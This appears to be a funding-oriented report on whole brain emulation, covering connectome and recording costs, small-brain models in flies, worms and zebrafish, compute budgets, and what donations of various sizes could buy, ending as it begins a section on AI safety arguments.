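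Nobody has come close to tracing neurons this way. *A First Step for Expansion X-Ray Microscopy* (2026) reports what its author believes are the first X-ray images of cells in expanded tissue. They show cell bodies but no fibres, because the gold stain also stuck to too many other things. The images came from a laboratory X-ray source much slower than a synchrotron.

Collins and colleagues still recommend exploring X-rays before anyone makes a huge investment in a human connectome. They think expansion microscopy might make a human connectome feasible in 25 to 50 years, though they call this estimate highly uncertain. They think electron microscopy is unlikely to make it feasible for a very long time. They wrote before PATHFINDER, when tracing looked like a larger obstacle than it does now, but better software doesn't make a brain this size easier to preserve or cut.

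## The case for emulating a small brain first

A donor could pay for a complete map of a mouse or human brain and still be unable to emulate the brain, because the map would leave out much of what determines how neurons behave. Nobody knows which of the missing details an emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues, whose project Schons led, think the cheapest way to find out is to study a fruit fly or a young zebrafish. They would collect every kind of data they can from a brain small enough to measure thoroughly, build a model, and test which kinds of data the model can do without. Schons estimates this would cost around $100 million.

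The evidence so far is encouraging for short reflexes in the fly, but there is much less of it for anything that depends on learning, mood or hunger.

### What a wiring map leaves out

A digital neuron is a formula with adjustable numbers, such as the strength of each synapse and the time the cell takes to recover after firing. Schons estimates that a fairly simple digital neuron has 100 to 10,000 of these numbers, so a fly's 140,000 neurons would need between 14 million and 1.4 billion. A connectome supplies the synapse counts, but most of the other numbers have to come from other sources.

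Activity recordings show how neurons respond to their inputs. Researchers use some recordings to set the model's parameters and hold back others to test it. Molecular annotation helps determine whether a synapse excites or inhibits, and how strongly.

Neuromodulators are chemicals, such as dopamine and the small proteins called neuropeptides, that change how whole circuits respond. They are one reason a hungry fly and a full one react differently to the same drop of sugar. Even the roundworm, with its 300 neurons, has 461 known pairings of neuropeptides with receptors. Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that includes any of these pairings.

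The update rules are even harder. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* points out that microscopes that can see a synapse in enough detail also destroy the tissue, so researchers can't examine the same synapse twice. Most existing models therefore keep their synapses fixed. An emulation with fixed synapses might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form a memory. Small errors in the rules could also matter, since common drugs that slightly alter brain chemistry can impair memory or change someone's emotional responses.

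### Why nobody can record a whole mammalian brain

Schons calculates that a full recording of a mouse brain would need 14 billion measurements a second, or 200 for each of its 70 million neurons. The largest optical recordings measure about a million neurons 20 times a second each, about a 700th of the total needed.

Brain tissue scatters light, so better cameras won't make it possible to record a whole mouse brain. A two-photon microscope, which uses infrared light to image deeper than an ordinary one, reaches 0.6 to 0.8 millimetres into a mouse brain, while a cube with the volume of that brain would be about eight millimetres wide. Electrodes can go deeper, but each implant records at most about 1,000 neurons and damages the tissue it passes through. At that rate, covering a mouse brain would take 70,000 implants. Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording in mammals to remain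 extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.

Imaging dead tissue has no such limit, since a project can take more time or buy more microscopes. Researchers will therefore probably map mammalian brains without matching recordings of their activity, and modellers will have to infer what each neuron does from its shape, connections and molecules. To learn how to do that, they need an animal in which they can measure both structure and activity. This is the best argument for starting with a small brain, and it holds even if mouse maps become very cheap.

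Small animals are easier to record, though nobody has yet recorded 90 percent of the neurons in any of them at once. Young zebrafish, whose brains are transparent, come closest. Microscopes can follow 70,000 to 80,000 of their roughly 100,000 neurons about once a second, which is around a hundred times too slow for the fastest neurons. A newer method that detects voltage directly has measured 25,000 to 33,000 neurons 200 times a second, but only in one fish.

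Flies are harder to image because air-filled breathing tubes run through their brains and scatter light. Researchers have imaged nearly the whole fly brain at high speed, but they couldn't tell individual cells apart. The fish has good whole-brain recordings but, unlike the fly, no finished map.

### What forty years of worm research have shown

The obvious objection is that scientists have had a worm connectome since 1986 and still can't emulate a worm. If they haven't managed to emulate about 300 neurons in forty years, they seem unlikely to succeed with a fly, which has about 140,000.

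Schons replies that the worm is hard to record. Its head swings by nearly twice its own diameter each second, and its body twists into shapes that tracking software can't follow. The best recordings capture about half the neurons in worms held still and less than a third in worms that can crawl. OpenWorm, a volunteer project started in 2011, had to use values from other species for many electrical properties because so few people had measured them in worms.

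The most advanced worm model, BAAIWorm (2024), simulates 136 neurons in detail and connects them to a body with 96 muscles, so that movement changes what the worm senses next. The model crawls in a realistic zigzag towards a chemical source. But it can't learn, and its developers checked only five of the neurons against electrical recordings.

Other experiments show why the wiring map alone wasn't enough to emulate the worm. Researchers used light to switch on individual neurons in the worm's head and measured how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took different routes from those expected from the wiring, partly because neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals outside synapses. Worms of the same age and sex can also differ in 40 to 50 percent of their synaptic connections.

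Another team trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms instead of modeling the biology. The networks predicted activity about 20 time steps of 0.7 seconds ahead. Zanichelli and colleagues report that, based on how quickly predictions improved with more data, reaching 180 steps would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

The worm's history is good evidence that a map isn't enough, but weaker evidence that emulation is out of reach, because nobody has paid for a single large project to collect the missing data. The worm may also be a poor guide to larger brains, since only a few of its neurons appear to fire the sharp electrical spikes that most fly and mammalian neurons use.

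### The zebrafish with both kinds of data

Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus have spent years working to record a young zebrafish's brain activity and map the wiring of the same brain. After hundreds of failed or partial attempts, they recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one fish for two hours. The fish's head was fixed in place, but its attempts to swim changed the patterns it saw, and it went through nine tasks. The team then scanned the same brain with an electron microscope.

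They released the recordings in 2025 as a public test called ZAPBench, in which models predict the fish's future brain activity. Early models did fairly well over short periods and worse over longer ones. Schons expected the wiring map to follow in 2026. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* described the company's fish research as ongoing, so the main test, whether the map improves the predictions, may not have happened yet.

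A staged programme would also have to combine data from many animals, and the evidence from fish is mixed. Training a model on two other fish first didn't improve its predictions for the main fish, though Zanichelli and colleagues caution against reading much into a single early attempt. In an older study, researchers mapped the wiring of about 3,000 neurons in a part of one fish's brainstem that controls eye position. A very simple model of that wiring correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position, measured in 20 other fish.

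The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019. In his earlier guide, Schons planned to map and record roughly fifty animals, and the $100 million budget leaves at most $2 million for each, so the cost has to fall at least fivefold. He expects later datasets to be much cheaper than the first, and much of the $10 million went on trial and error. But even at $5 million each, fifty animals would cost $250 million, so a donor would do better to plan for the low hundreds of millions.

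### What the 2024 fly model predicted

The strongest evidence that wiring alone can explain behaviour comes from a fly model that Philip Shiu and his colleagues published in 2024. Shiu also co-wrote the report by Zanichelli and colleagues and now heads engineering at Eon Systems, a company that builds fly emulations, so he has a stake in how people interpret the result.

The model covers more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Each digital neuron adds up its inputs, slowly loses the accumulated charge, and fires when the total passes a threshold. All the neurons follow the same formula, and the strength of the connection from neuron i to neuron j is

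w(i→j) = W × s(i) × n(i→j)

Here n is the number of synapses in the connectome, and s is +1 if software classified neuron i as excitatory and −1 if it classified it as inhibitory. W is a single number for the whole brain and the only parameter the team fitted. They chose it so that when sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts would fire at about 80 percent of its maximum rate.

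The team then stimulated other taste neurons in the model, and neurons that detect movement of the antennae, and predicted which cells would respond and whether the fly would feed or groom. They checked the predictions by imaging real flies, silencing particular neurons and activating others with light. The model was right in 91 percent of 164 cases. It also suggested that one little-understood group of taste neurons suppresses feeding, which experiments supported. Shuffling the strengths of the connections changed the model's activity substantially, so its results depended partly on the real wiring.

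Most of the model brain stayed silent throughout. Its neurons fire only when something stimulates them, whereas many real neurons fire all the time. Inhibiting a silent neuron has no visible effect, so the model can miss pathways that work by reducing activity. It also leaves out gap junctions, treats dopamine as simply excitatory, cannot learn, and has no body.

The 91 percent therefore applies to short paths from sensation to movement in two well-studied systems, one of which the team had used to set W. That is still remarkable for a model with one fitted number, but it is weak evidence of how the model would do on courtship, sleep or learning, where it would probably do much worse.

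Testing the rest of the fly brain would mean measuring how neurons affect one another. Its 140,000 neurons form nearly 20 billion possible pairs, but only about 0.01 percent of them, or about two million, share a synapse. One group has proposed testing only those pairs. The proposal assumes that unconnected neurons have little direct effect on each other, which was often untrue in the worm.

### Fly research in 2026

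In March 2026 Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and starts to eat. The company announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. Its technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a more modest result. The team joined Shiu's brain model to an existing model of the fly's visual system and an existing virtual body with 87 joints.

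Every 15 milliseconds, the software converts what the body touches and tastes into activity in the matching sensory neurons. The brain model responds, and the software reads a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a real fly's brain to its body. Two of the neurons it reads control steering, another sets the walking speed, and others trigger grooming or feeding.

These commands adjust separate controllers, which the team trained to imitate a walking fly, rather than moving the legs directly. People chose by hand how strongly each command would act. The visual system runs but has little influence on behaviour, and Eon Systems calls its activity somewhat "decorative". The simulated fly doesn't learn, and the model largely omits hunger and other internal states. The company accepts that the demonstration doesn't prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's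 behaviour.

A rival experiment showed that a virtual fly's ability to walk is weak evidence that its brain has been emulated accurately. Two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected a simulated worm connectome to a virtual fly body and trained the combination to walk, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. A worm has no legs, so the ability to walk must have come from the training. Srinivas Turaga of Janelia told the magazine that any random network might produce a walking fly if connected the way Eon's was. Shiu agreed that Eon's fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

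This criticism applies to the body more than to the brain model, whose predictions Shiu's team had tested separately. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggested an obvious control, replacing the connectome with a randomly connected one to see whether the fly still behaves the same way. Any project that spends $100 million on an emulation should include this test from the start. Zanichelli and colleagues list the lack of agreed tests among the field's main problems. Without such tests, a donor couldn't tell a successful emulation from a simulated body trained to behave like the animal.

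Brain maps have improved faster than brain models. In June 2026, *Nature* published a fly connectome that traces how the nervous system interacts with the rest of the body, which earlier maps had left out (The Transmitter, *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*). The connectome suggests that local circuits control much of the fly's behaviour, so a model of the brain alone may be missing part of what controls it.

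In September a separate team published the map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. It contains 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*, and is the largest complete map so far. Researchers can now compare male and female brains synapse by synapse, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). The nerve cord is useful for emulation because it contains the circuits that link the brain's commands to the legs. Eon replaced those circuits with trained controllers.

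### A budget in three stages

Schons gives a price and a date for each stage, and makes the later ones conditional on the first.

| Brain | Cost of a first emulation | Date | How far off he thinks it could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under a million neurons (fly or young fish) | About $100 million | In three to eight years (2029–2034) | Not stated |
| Mouse | About $1 billion | 2030s | Ten times the cost, ten years later |
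| Human | Tens of billions | Late 2040s | Ten times the cost, 20 to 50 years later |

At the upper end of these ranges, a mouse emulation would cost $10 billion and be finished in the 2040s, while a human emulation would cost hundreds of billions and might not be finished until the 2090s. Schons bases the mouse date on dozens of conversations with experts and on trends in the technology. The Allen Institute also gives three to eight years for a fly and a fish, but it was describing a report that one of its scientists co-wrote, so its estimate isn't independent.

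The prices are for generic brains. Researchers would combine data from many animals or people, so the result wouldn't have any one individual's memories or personality. Emulating a particular person would be a further step, which Schons doesn't price.

The mouse budget depends heavily on the results of the first stage. By his earlier figures, a first mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million and each later one $30–90 million. A billion dollars would buy between 8 and 27 more maps after the first, with nothing left for recordings, experiments or modelling. If emulating a mouse required mapping fifty animals, as in the insect plan, the maps alone would cost about $1.7–4.7 billion. The $1 billion budget is plausible only if work on flies and fish shows that a few mouse brains are enough.

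The best financial argument for starting with a small brain is that a funder could discover expensive mistakes early. If an emulation needs hundreds of molecular labels instead of a few, the funder could learn this in the first stage for about $100 million, before paying for a mouse scan that recorded the wrong things. The lessons might not fully apply to mice, because flies and fish lack a mammalian cortex. Schons suggests a series of progressively larger studies, probably costing tens of millions of dollars, to find out how well researchers can infer activity from structure and molecules.

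### Why the human emulation costs less than the human map

Schons estimates that a first human connectome would cost roughly $100 billion at today's costs. His estimate for a human emulation is lower because it is a forecast for the late 2040s.

This does not require an extreme fall in cost. A map that costs $100 billion today would cost about $22 billion by 2048 if the cost halved every ten years. If it halved every five years, as the price per neuron has since the 1980s, the map would cost about $5 billion by then.

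A donor who wanted to start a human project now would face the higher price, plus the cost of everything a map leaves out.

### The price of learning how synapses change

The update rules could be the largest of those extra costs. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates the cost of measuring them directly. The estimate is rough, and the paper's author says that the AI model Claude wrote most of the appendix containing it.

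Technicians would grow neurons from stem cells for one to three months, stimulate them in a controlled way, wait, and then preserve them. Reading the molecular state of a few cells with a microscope would take 15 to 60 minutes. This destroys the cells, so each measurement shows only one moment, and following a change over time requires many separate cultures.

| Measurements | Microscopes | Cost of a one-year programme |
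|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | About $5 million |
| 1 million | 60 | About $100 million |
| 10 million | 600 | $0.5–1 billion |
| 100 million | 6,000 | $5–10 billion |

Nobody knows which row applies. A million measurements might be enough if each type of neuron follows its own rules regardless of its neighbours. If the rules depend on combinations of cell types and chemical conditions, it could take 100 million or more. Neurons in a dish may also behave differently from those in a brain, in which case even the largest programme could give the wrong rules.

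Ten million measurements could use up Schons's whole mouse budget, and 100 million would cost a good part of his human budget. But the field would probably have to pay for these measurements only once, because people differ more in their wiring than in the rules that govern how that wiring changes. Simulating the chemistry of a synapse would give more information per measurement, but at $20,000 to $2 million each, such simulations are far too expensive today.

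Work on small brains could narrow this range of cost estimates, because a proposed set of rules is easier to test on an animal that has few neurons and learns simple things. Flies, for example, remember rejection by a mate, and young zebrafish learn to avoid places where they have received electric shocks. A model that learned these things in the same way as the animal would be the first good sign that the lower estimates are realistic.

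### What it costs to run an emulation

Computing is a minor expense for the first two stages. A single graphics chip can simulate an insect's nervous system, and Schons estimates that a mouse brain made of the simplest digital neurons would need about 20. At $2 per chip-hour, the mouse simulation would cost about $40 an hour.

The memo estimates that emulating a human brain would take 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, which are Nvidia graphics chips made for AI, with a middle figure of 20,000. At the same price per chip, running the emulation at normal human speed on 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year.

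Memory determines how many chips it would take to emulate a human brain. Most neurons fire only a few times a second, so the software can update a synapse only when a signal arrives. The arithmetic then takes about 5,000 H100s, compared with more than 200,000 if all 170 trillion or so synapses were updated 10,000 times a second. But the state of every synapse still has to be in memory, which comes to about 3.5 million gigabytes. At 80 gigabytes per H100, that takes about 44,000 chips.

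That works out at about 44,000 chips, or nearly $90,000 an hour. The memo's figure of 20,000 depends on engineers being able to delete many of the weakest synapses without changing how the brain behaves, which nobody has tested on a realistic brain model. Newer chips with more memory would help more reliably. About 12,000 chips with 288 gigabytes each, the largest size that Zanichelli and colleagues list, could hold every synapse, though each would cost more to rent.

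Communication between chips could slow all of this down. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion very simple neurons on 14,000 graphics chips, with guessed wiring and about a tenth to a fifth of the real number of synapses. Simulating five minutes of brain activity took ten hours, mostly because the chips were waiting for signals from one another. At that speed, simulating an hour of brain activity on 20,000 H100s would cost $4.8 million.

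## What donations of different sizes would buy, and how soon

A gift of $10 million could pay for one good tool or a modest dataset within about five years. A gift of $100 million probably wouldn't finish a mouse connectome, and it would achieve more if the donor split it between building better tools and emulating a small brain. The field has too few people and proven methods for a donor to spend more than a billion dollars well this decade.

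Zanichelli and colleagues list project ideas at six budget levels. Each level is a minimum, so their hundred-million level covers anything up to nearly a billion. The table below shows the main projects from their list. The dates for the two smallest gifts are rough guesses, and most of the others come from Schons.

| Gift | What the donor would have at the end | When | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
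| $100,000 | A benchmark, a catalogue of public data or a small laboratory pilot | About a year | Other researchers don't use it |
| $1 million | Brain tissue labelled for about 100 molecules, a prize competition or a new organisation's first year | One to three years | Nobody pays for the next stage |
| $10 million | A new tool from an FRO, or a map of 10 cubic mm of mouse brain | Three to five years | The tool works only on small samples, or the map duplicates others |
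| $100 million | An insect emulation, or much of a first mouse connectome | Three to eight years | The real cost is two or three times the gift |
| $1 billion | A mouse emulation | Mid-2030s at the earliest | The scans leave out something the emulation needs |
| $10 billion | A share in an international programme to emulate a human brain | Late 2040s at the earliest | The map alone costs more than the gift |

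### Up to a million dollars

Schons budgets $150,000 a year for each employee, so $100,000 pays for one person for eight months. That is enough to run a test others have left undone, such as the control Benjamin Cowley suggested for Eon's virtual fly, which would replace the fly's wiring with random connections. The brain model and the body already exist and need little computing, so nearly all the cost would be the researcher's time. Later donors would then know whether the virtual fly's behaviour depends on its connectome.

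This budget or the next one up could also pay for a survey of the field. Zanichelli and colleagues began theirs in November 2024 and finished it in January 2026, with help from 41 outside experts and money from three small funders. They also built an online calculator that itemises costs for a chosen animal and imaging method, with formulas that anyone can check or change.

With $1 million, a donor could label about 100 kinds of molecule in a sample of brain tissue. E11 Bio's pilot imaged 23 proteins, and nobody knows how many an emulation needs. The same sum would pay for fully correcting the tracings of about 400 neurons, which could then be used to train tracing software. This assumes Schons's estimate that a complex mouse neuron takes 50 hours of work at $50 an hour. Using the $1 million to start a new organisation would be riskier, because a team of ten costs $7.5 million in salaries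 over five years and other funders would have to pay most of that.

Lobbying is another option, but a general increase in the budget of the NIH's BRAIN Initiative would probably add little for brain mapping. Congress sets that budget every year (NIH BRAIN Initiative, *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget*), and for 2026 it was $429 million (Cummings 2026). A campaign that raised it by 1 percent would bring in $4.3 million a year, but mapping might gain only $300,000 of that, because BRAIN CONNECTS, the programme for mapping whole brains, gets about 7 percent of the total. A campaign would have to target BRAIN CONNECTS directly to be worth a million dollars.

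### Around $10 million

FROs usually have 10 to 30 staff and last about five years. At Schons's salary figure, the staff would cost $7.5–22.5 million before any equipment, so $10 million pays for a small FRO.

The obvious example is E11 Bio, which Payne describes as a philanthropically funded non-profit and one of the first focused research organizations. By December 2024 it had spent two years assembling its team, which would put the end of a normal five-year term around 2027. Its funding has so far produced a published method for barcoding neurons and data from 0.01 cubic millimetres of mouse hippocampus. Payne said E11 needed more microscopes and image-processing capacity to reach larger volumes, and a donor could pay for both.

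E11's method goes back to an earlier grant from Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, to Ed Boyden's group at MIT, where researchers had invented expansion microscopy. Marblestone, Dudley and Boyden made the group's case for the work in *What is the value of a scalable, accessible, molecularly annotated connectomics technology?*, a proposal that appears to date from the mid-2010s. They planned to expand tissue more than 20-fold, give each neuron a molecular barcode, and read the result with ordinary microscopes. They wanted a cheap method that many laboratories could use, and considered the lower cost perhaps the most important result.

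About a decade later, each part of the plan works separately. Researchers have expanded tissue more than 20-fold, and E11, which counts Boyden's laboratory among its collaborators, has read barcodes in tissue expanded fivefold, but nobody has published a connectome that combines the two. How much of this the grant caused is hard to tell, since expansion microscopy attracted many other funders. Marblestone and colleagues also presented their approach as an alternative to tracing neurons with large-scale machine learning, but machine learning has since produced the biggest saving in proofreading. The grant looks like a reasonable success for science, but a donor who expected cheap connectomes within five years would have been disappointed.

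Developing better microscopes can cost less than an FRO. A Chicago team received $4.8 million over three years from the BRAIN Initiative to adapt photoemission electron microscopy for brain mapping, according to UChicago News' *UChicago part of cross-Chicago university collaboration to map the brain*. At the speed and hourly cost that Kording and colleagues list for this kind of microscope, imaging a mouse brain would take one microscope eight years and cost about $20 million. Wellcome estimates $300 million for imaging, so if the new microscopes work on a whole brain, they would save about $280 million, far more than the grant.

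The other main option at this level is a map of 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, which would plausibly cost roughly $8–14 million. Imaging would cost $6 million at Wellcome's rate, segmentation less than $1 million, and proofreading $1.5–7.4 million at the speed of PATHFINDER, Google's tracing software.

But the NIH already pays for two maps of this size, one led by Harvard and one by the Allen Institute. A third map would add little unless it covered a different region or included molecular labels. A donor might do more good by replacing funding that the existing teams lose. The NIH gave Harvard $3.3 million through its main grant in 2024, and the government cancelled the grant the next year. Replacing a year of that funding would have cost a third as much as a new map and kept a trained team together.

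### Two ways to spend $100 million

Suppose a donor has $100 million to spend over five years and can either put all of it into a mouse connectome or split it. The amounts below are illustrative, but they use the prices given earlier where available.

| Item | All on a mouse map | Split |
|---|---|---|
| 28 electron microscopes, with upkeep | $28 million | |
| 40 staff for five years | $30 million | |
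| Segmentation | $27 million | |
| Disks for the raw images | $11 million | |
| Staining and cutting | $4 million | $6 million |
| Corrected neurons and tracing software | | $20 million |
| An FRO for expansion and barcoding | | $20 million |
| 25 small brains, recorded and mapped | | $37.5 million |
| Reference map, modelling and virtual body | | $11 million |
| Benchmarks and coordination | | $4 million |
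| Reserve | | $1.5 million |

The first plan would produce images of a whole mouse brain and an automatic tracing full of errors. Its budget excludes proofreading, which would cost another $74–372 million even at PATHFINDER's speed, for a total of $174–472 million. Schons's figure of $200–300 million for a first mouse connectome falls within that range.

Even this is optimistic, because it assumes cheap refitted microscopes and a small staff. At Wellcome's rate, $100 million would image only a third of the brain and leave nothing for segmentation. Schons reports that people behind E11's barcoding think $150 million might produce several connectomes in three years. His own budget for several is $300–500 million, or perhaps half that with optimistic settings. None of these sources estimates that $100 million would buy a finished map, but the table by Zanichelli and colleagues puts the cost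 of a first mouse connectome at that level.

If staining and cutting are ready by 2028, as the NIH planned, five years of imaging would end in 2033. The donor would then have a dataset, but someone would still have to pay to correct it before it became a connectome. That might still turn out well, because tracing software will probably improve a lot by then. But the plan depends on every step working on the same few brains. If the stain doesn't reach the centre evenly, the donor would be left with only the 28 microscopes and what was learned from the attempt.

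The split plan would pay for half of Schons's insect programme. He budgets $100 million for the full programme, with $1 million for one annotated reference map, $75 million for fifty animals, $10 million for a virtual body and experiments on neuromodulators, and the rest as a buffer. He gives no price for working out how connections grow and change, so his total is a minimum. Half the animals, twenty-five, would cost $37.5 million at his prices. If each animal cost $5 million, the same money would cover only seven, which might be too few to tell the features that all flies or all fish share from those of one individual.

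Most of the $20 million for tracing would pay for corrected neurons. At $2,500 each, $10 million would buy about 4,000, compared with the roughly 1,700 axons that people had corrected in the MICrONS block by January 2025. A project could choose neurons from the white matter, brainstem and other tissue on which tracing software has had the least training. The $20 million would pay for itself if it cut the cost of proofreading one mouse brain by 5 to 27 percent, or one human brain by 0.02 percent.

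By about 2032, this donor would have matched recordings and maps from 7 to 25 small brains, a model that either predicts behaviour or fails in informative ways, and cheaper methods for whoever next maps a mouse brain. Some of the projects would probably fail, but one failure wouldn't ruin the others. Splitting the money is the better plan for a donor acting alone. The mouse map would make more sense if a second funder had promised the remaining $100–400 million, or if several teams had already stained and cut a whole mouse brain without losing slices.

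Neither plan tests whether software can work out how mouse neurons behave from their structure, a test Schons considers essential before a mouse emulation. He suggests collecting 50 to 500 "mm³-hours" of matched recordings and maps (the volume of tissue multiplied by the hours of recording). At ten hours per cubic millimetre, that is 5 to 50 cubic millimetres of tissue. He thinks each cubic millimetre could eventually cost $0.5–5 million, so the data would cost $2.5–250 million. He guesses the whole study would cost around $100 million, and he knew of no such project under way.

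### A billion dollars and more

The EU has already funded a brain project on this scale, the Human Brain Project, which launched in 2013 with roughly €1 billion over a decade. It took over some goals from Blue Brain, a Swiss effort begun in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain. Schons credits Blue Brain with useful tools and data but says that several of its original goals were harder to reach than expected. Blue Brain's rat models included as many as 4.2 million neurons, less than a tenth of the brain. The modellers had to guess most of the wiring, because nobody had mapped more than about a cubic millimetre of any rodent brain.

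A billion dollars would buy more now, because the methods for collecting the missing data are much better. But a donor could still make the same mistake by building a large scanning centre before work on small brains had shown which molecules matter. The centre could then collect the wrong data. Zanichelli and colleagues also list partial human connectomes at this level of funding. At the light microscopy costs estimated earlier, $1 billion would cover about 1 to 2 percent of a human brain, and only if software did all the correcting.

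The proposal for $10 billion is an international coalition like CERN or the Human Genome Project, which would begin in about a decade or later. Zanichelli and colleagues put the budget threshold for a human connectome at $100 billion, ten times that amount. The Allen Institute says a human emulation is likely a few decades away.

The field couldn't absorb that much money soon anyway. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, and no more than 5,000 even counting those in overlapping fields. By comparison, CERN has 2,500 staff and works with over 12,000 outside scientists. If a ten-year, $10 billion programme spent half its money on salaries of $150,000, it would need over 3,300 people, nearly seven times as many as now work directly on emulation. Training them would take years, so early donations would be best spent on fellowships and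 doctoral places, which cost far less.

### What money can speed up

Imaging is the easiest step to speed up. Twenty-eight of Princeton's refitted microscopes would scan a mouse brain in five years, and 140 would do it in one. The extra 112 microscopes would cost $56 million, or $14 million for each year saved.

A project that rents its chips can speed up segmentation at no extra cost, because renting 4,000 chips for three to six months costs the same as renting 1,000 for one to two years. In principle, proofreading can also go faster at no extra cost, since 3,700 people could do in one year what 750 would do in five, but the project would spend much of that year training them.

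Chemical and biological steps are harder to speed up. Hiring more technicians doesn't make heavy metals soak into a whole mouse brain any faster. Neurons take one to three months to grow from stem cells, so an experiment on the update rules with three successive rounds would need three to nine months for growth alone.

Learning from mistakes is probably the slowest part, as the zebrafish team's hundreds of failed or partial attempts suggest. Donors can pay several teams to try different approaches at once, but the time saved by each extra team shrinks quickly. Suppose each attempt at a staining recipe takes a year and has a 30 percent chance of working. One team would need 3.3 years on average, three independent teams would need 1.5, and ten would need just over one. The first two extra teams would save about 1.8 years, and the next seven only about six months more. Scanning ten mice at once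 before anyone has checked the first would be a mistake, since all ten could have the same flaw.

With nearly unlimited money, a map of a mouse brain begun in early 2027 might be finished around 2030, after a year or so of work on the tissue, a year of imaging and a year of correction. Even that much money couldn't produce a map in 2028. On an ordinary budget, the map would take until 2033 or 2034.

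### Who pays for this work now

Zanichelli and colleagues put global funding for "basic neuroscience" at roughly $0.5 billion a year over the past 20 years. Readers could easily mistake this for brain emulation's budget, because the figure follows a sentence about how few people work on brain emulation. Schons's guide puts funding over the past ten years at about $8 billion, or $0.8 billion a year, excluding medical research. The two figures are consistent if the world spent only about $2 billion in the ten years before that.

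Neither figure can cover all spending on basic neuroscience. The BRAIN Initiative's budget alone grew from $100 million at its launch in 2013 to roughly $680 million in 2023, according to The Transmitter's *Establishing a baseline*. If it grew steadily, it totalled about $4 billion over the decade, half of Schons's figure for the entire world. Schons's estimate probably includes large named programmes but leaves out most ordinary grants to individual laboratories.

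Spending aimed at whole-brain maps or emulation is far smaller. BRAIN CONNECTS spends about $30 million a year, not all of it on connectomes. One of its 11 grants, worth $24 million over five years, went to a centre at Columbia's Zuckerman Institute for large-scale imaging of human brain circuits. As a check, employing 500 people at $150,000 each would cost $75 million a year. Total spending is probably in the tens of millions a year, so even $10 million a year from one donor would be a noticeable increase.

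Federal money has also become less dependable. The BRAIN Initiative's funding for 2026 was $429 million, a third more than the year before. That implies about $320 million for 2025, less than half of the 2023 peak. Cummings adds that the number of neuroscience grants fell by 37 percent in 2025.

Two projects announced in autumn 2026 don't appear to fill the gap. One is Davi Bock's, which has $19 million over five years from the National Science Foundation, a US government agency. The University of Vermont and UC San Diego share the award and will build an observatory where scientists from across biology can have samples imaged, to study anything from how a shark's eye works to how a parasite gets into the brain, according to the University of Vermont's *UVM Launches $19 Million National Observatory to Unlock Secrets of Neurobiology*. The observatory will also train people and improve electron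 microscopy, but mapping a whole mouse brain isn't among its aims.

The other is privately funded. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that Stanford will spend about 14,000 hours over five years scanning roughly 100 people, and will train an AI model on the results. The donors are the investor Mark Stevens, his wife Mary, and the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai, and Stanford won't disclose how much they gave. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes combining powerful MRI scanners, which locate brain activity to about a millimetre, with magnetic sensors that track it by the millisecond.

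A cubic millimetre of brain contains tens of thousands of neurons, so these scans can't show what any one of them does. The institute hopes a model trained on both kinds of data will work out finer detail, to a level "rivaling" recordings from inside the brain. Even if that works, the model would predict brain activity without reproducing the wiring behind it, so it would be a simulation by Sandberg and Bostrom's definition. Connectomes would still need just as much funding.

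### What would happen without the gift

A gift matters only as far as it changes what happens. The work most likely to be funded anyway is closest to existing programmes, including mapping another 10 cubic millimetres of mouse cortex or hippocampus and improving general-purpose tracing software, which Google is already doing. Money is better spent on corrected neurons from neglected regions than on another rival to PATHFINDER. Dozens of matched recordings and maps from small animals, and the study of structure and function in mice, are less likely to find other funders because each costs more than a normal grant and needs several specialities in one organisation.

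How much sooner private money could produce a map of a whole mouse brain depends on whether the NIH goes ahead with the second stage of its own project, which it hasn't decided. The NIH planned to finish mapping by 2033. A privately funded project that started imaging in 2028 and took five years would finish at the same time, so it would bring the map no closer if the NIH kept to its schedule. If Congress never funds the second stage, the private project could bring the map forward by a decade. A donor could wait for the decision and meanwhile spend perhaps $20–30 million on staining, cutting and software, which either project would use. Waiting is less attractive to a donor who expects AGI within a few years.

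Other donors may appear. *Funding and Framing Impact in the Neuro Frontier*, a neurotechnology newsletter, cites an essay in which Nan Ransohoff expects rising company valuations and stock market listings to bring $37–100 billion a year into philanthropy. A $100 million programme would use less than 0.3 percent of one year's new money. That makes it more likely that somebody will eventually fund a mouse connectome, but the largest new private gifts for modelling brains have so far gone to projects like Stanford's.

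Even if no other donor is interested, a gift could have less effect if it pays for staff hired away from existing emulation groups. A $100 million programme that spent half its money on staff over five years would employ about 67 people, equal to more than an eighth of the number now working directly on emulation. If it hired all of them from E11, the Allen Institute and similar groups, much of its progress would come at the expense of theirs. Recruiting from chip-making, robotics and commercial microscopy would bring more people into the field, with skills that a large scanning project lacks.

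## The safety case for paying for brain maps

There are two arguments that this work would make AI safer, and they support funding different things. The first is that a finished human emulation would start out with human values. The second is that maps, mostly of animal brains, might reveal the circuits that make mammals care about one another, and AI developers could then copy the useful parts. The second argument is stronger because it requires much less than a finished emulation. But it assumes that a wiring map would help researchers work out what an animal finds rewarding, and so far they have done this only in a few simple cases.

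### The argument that needs an emulation

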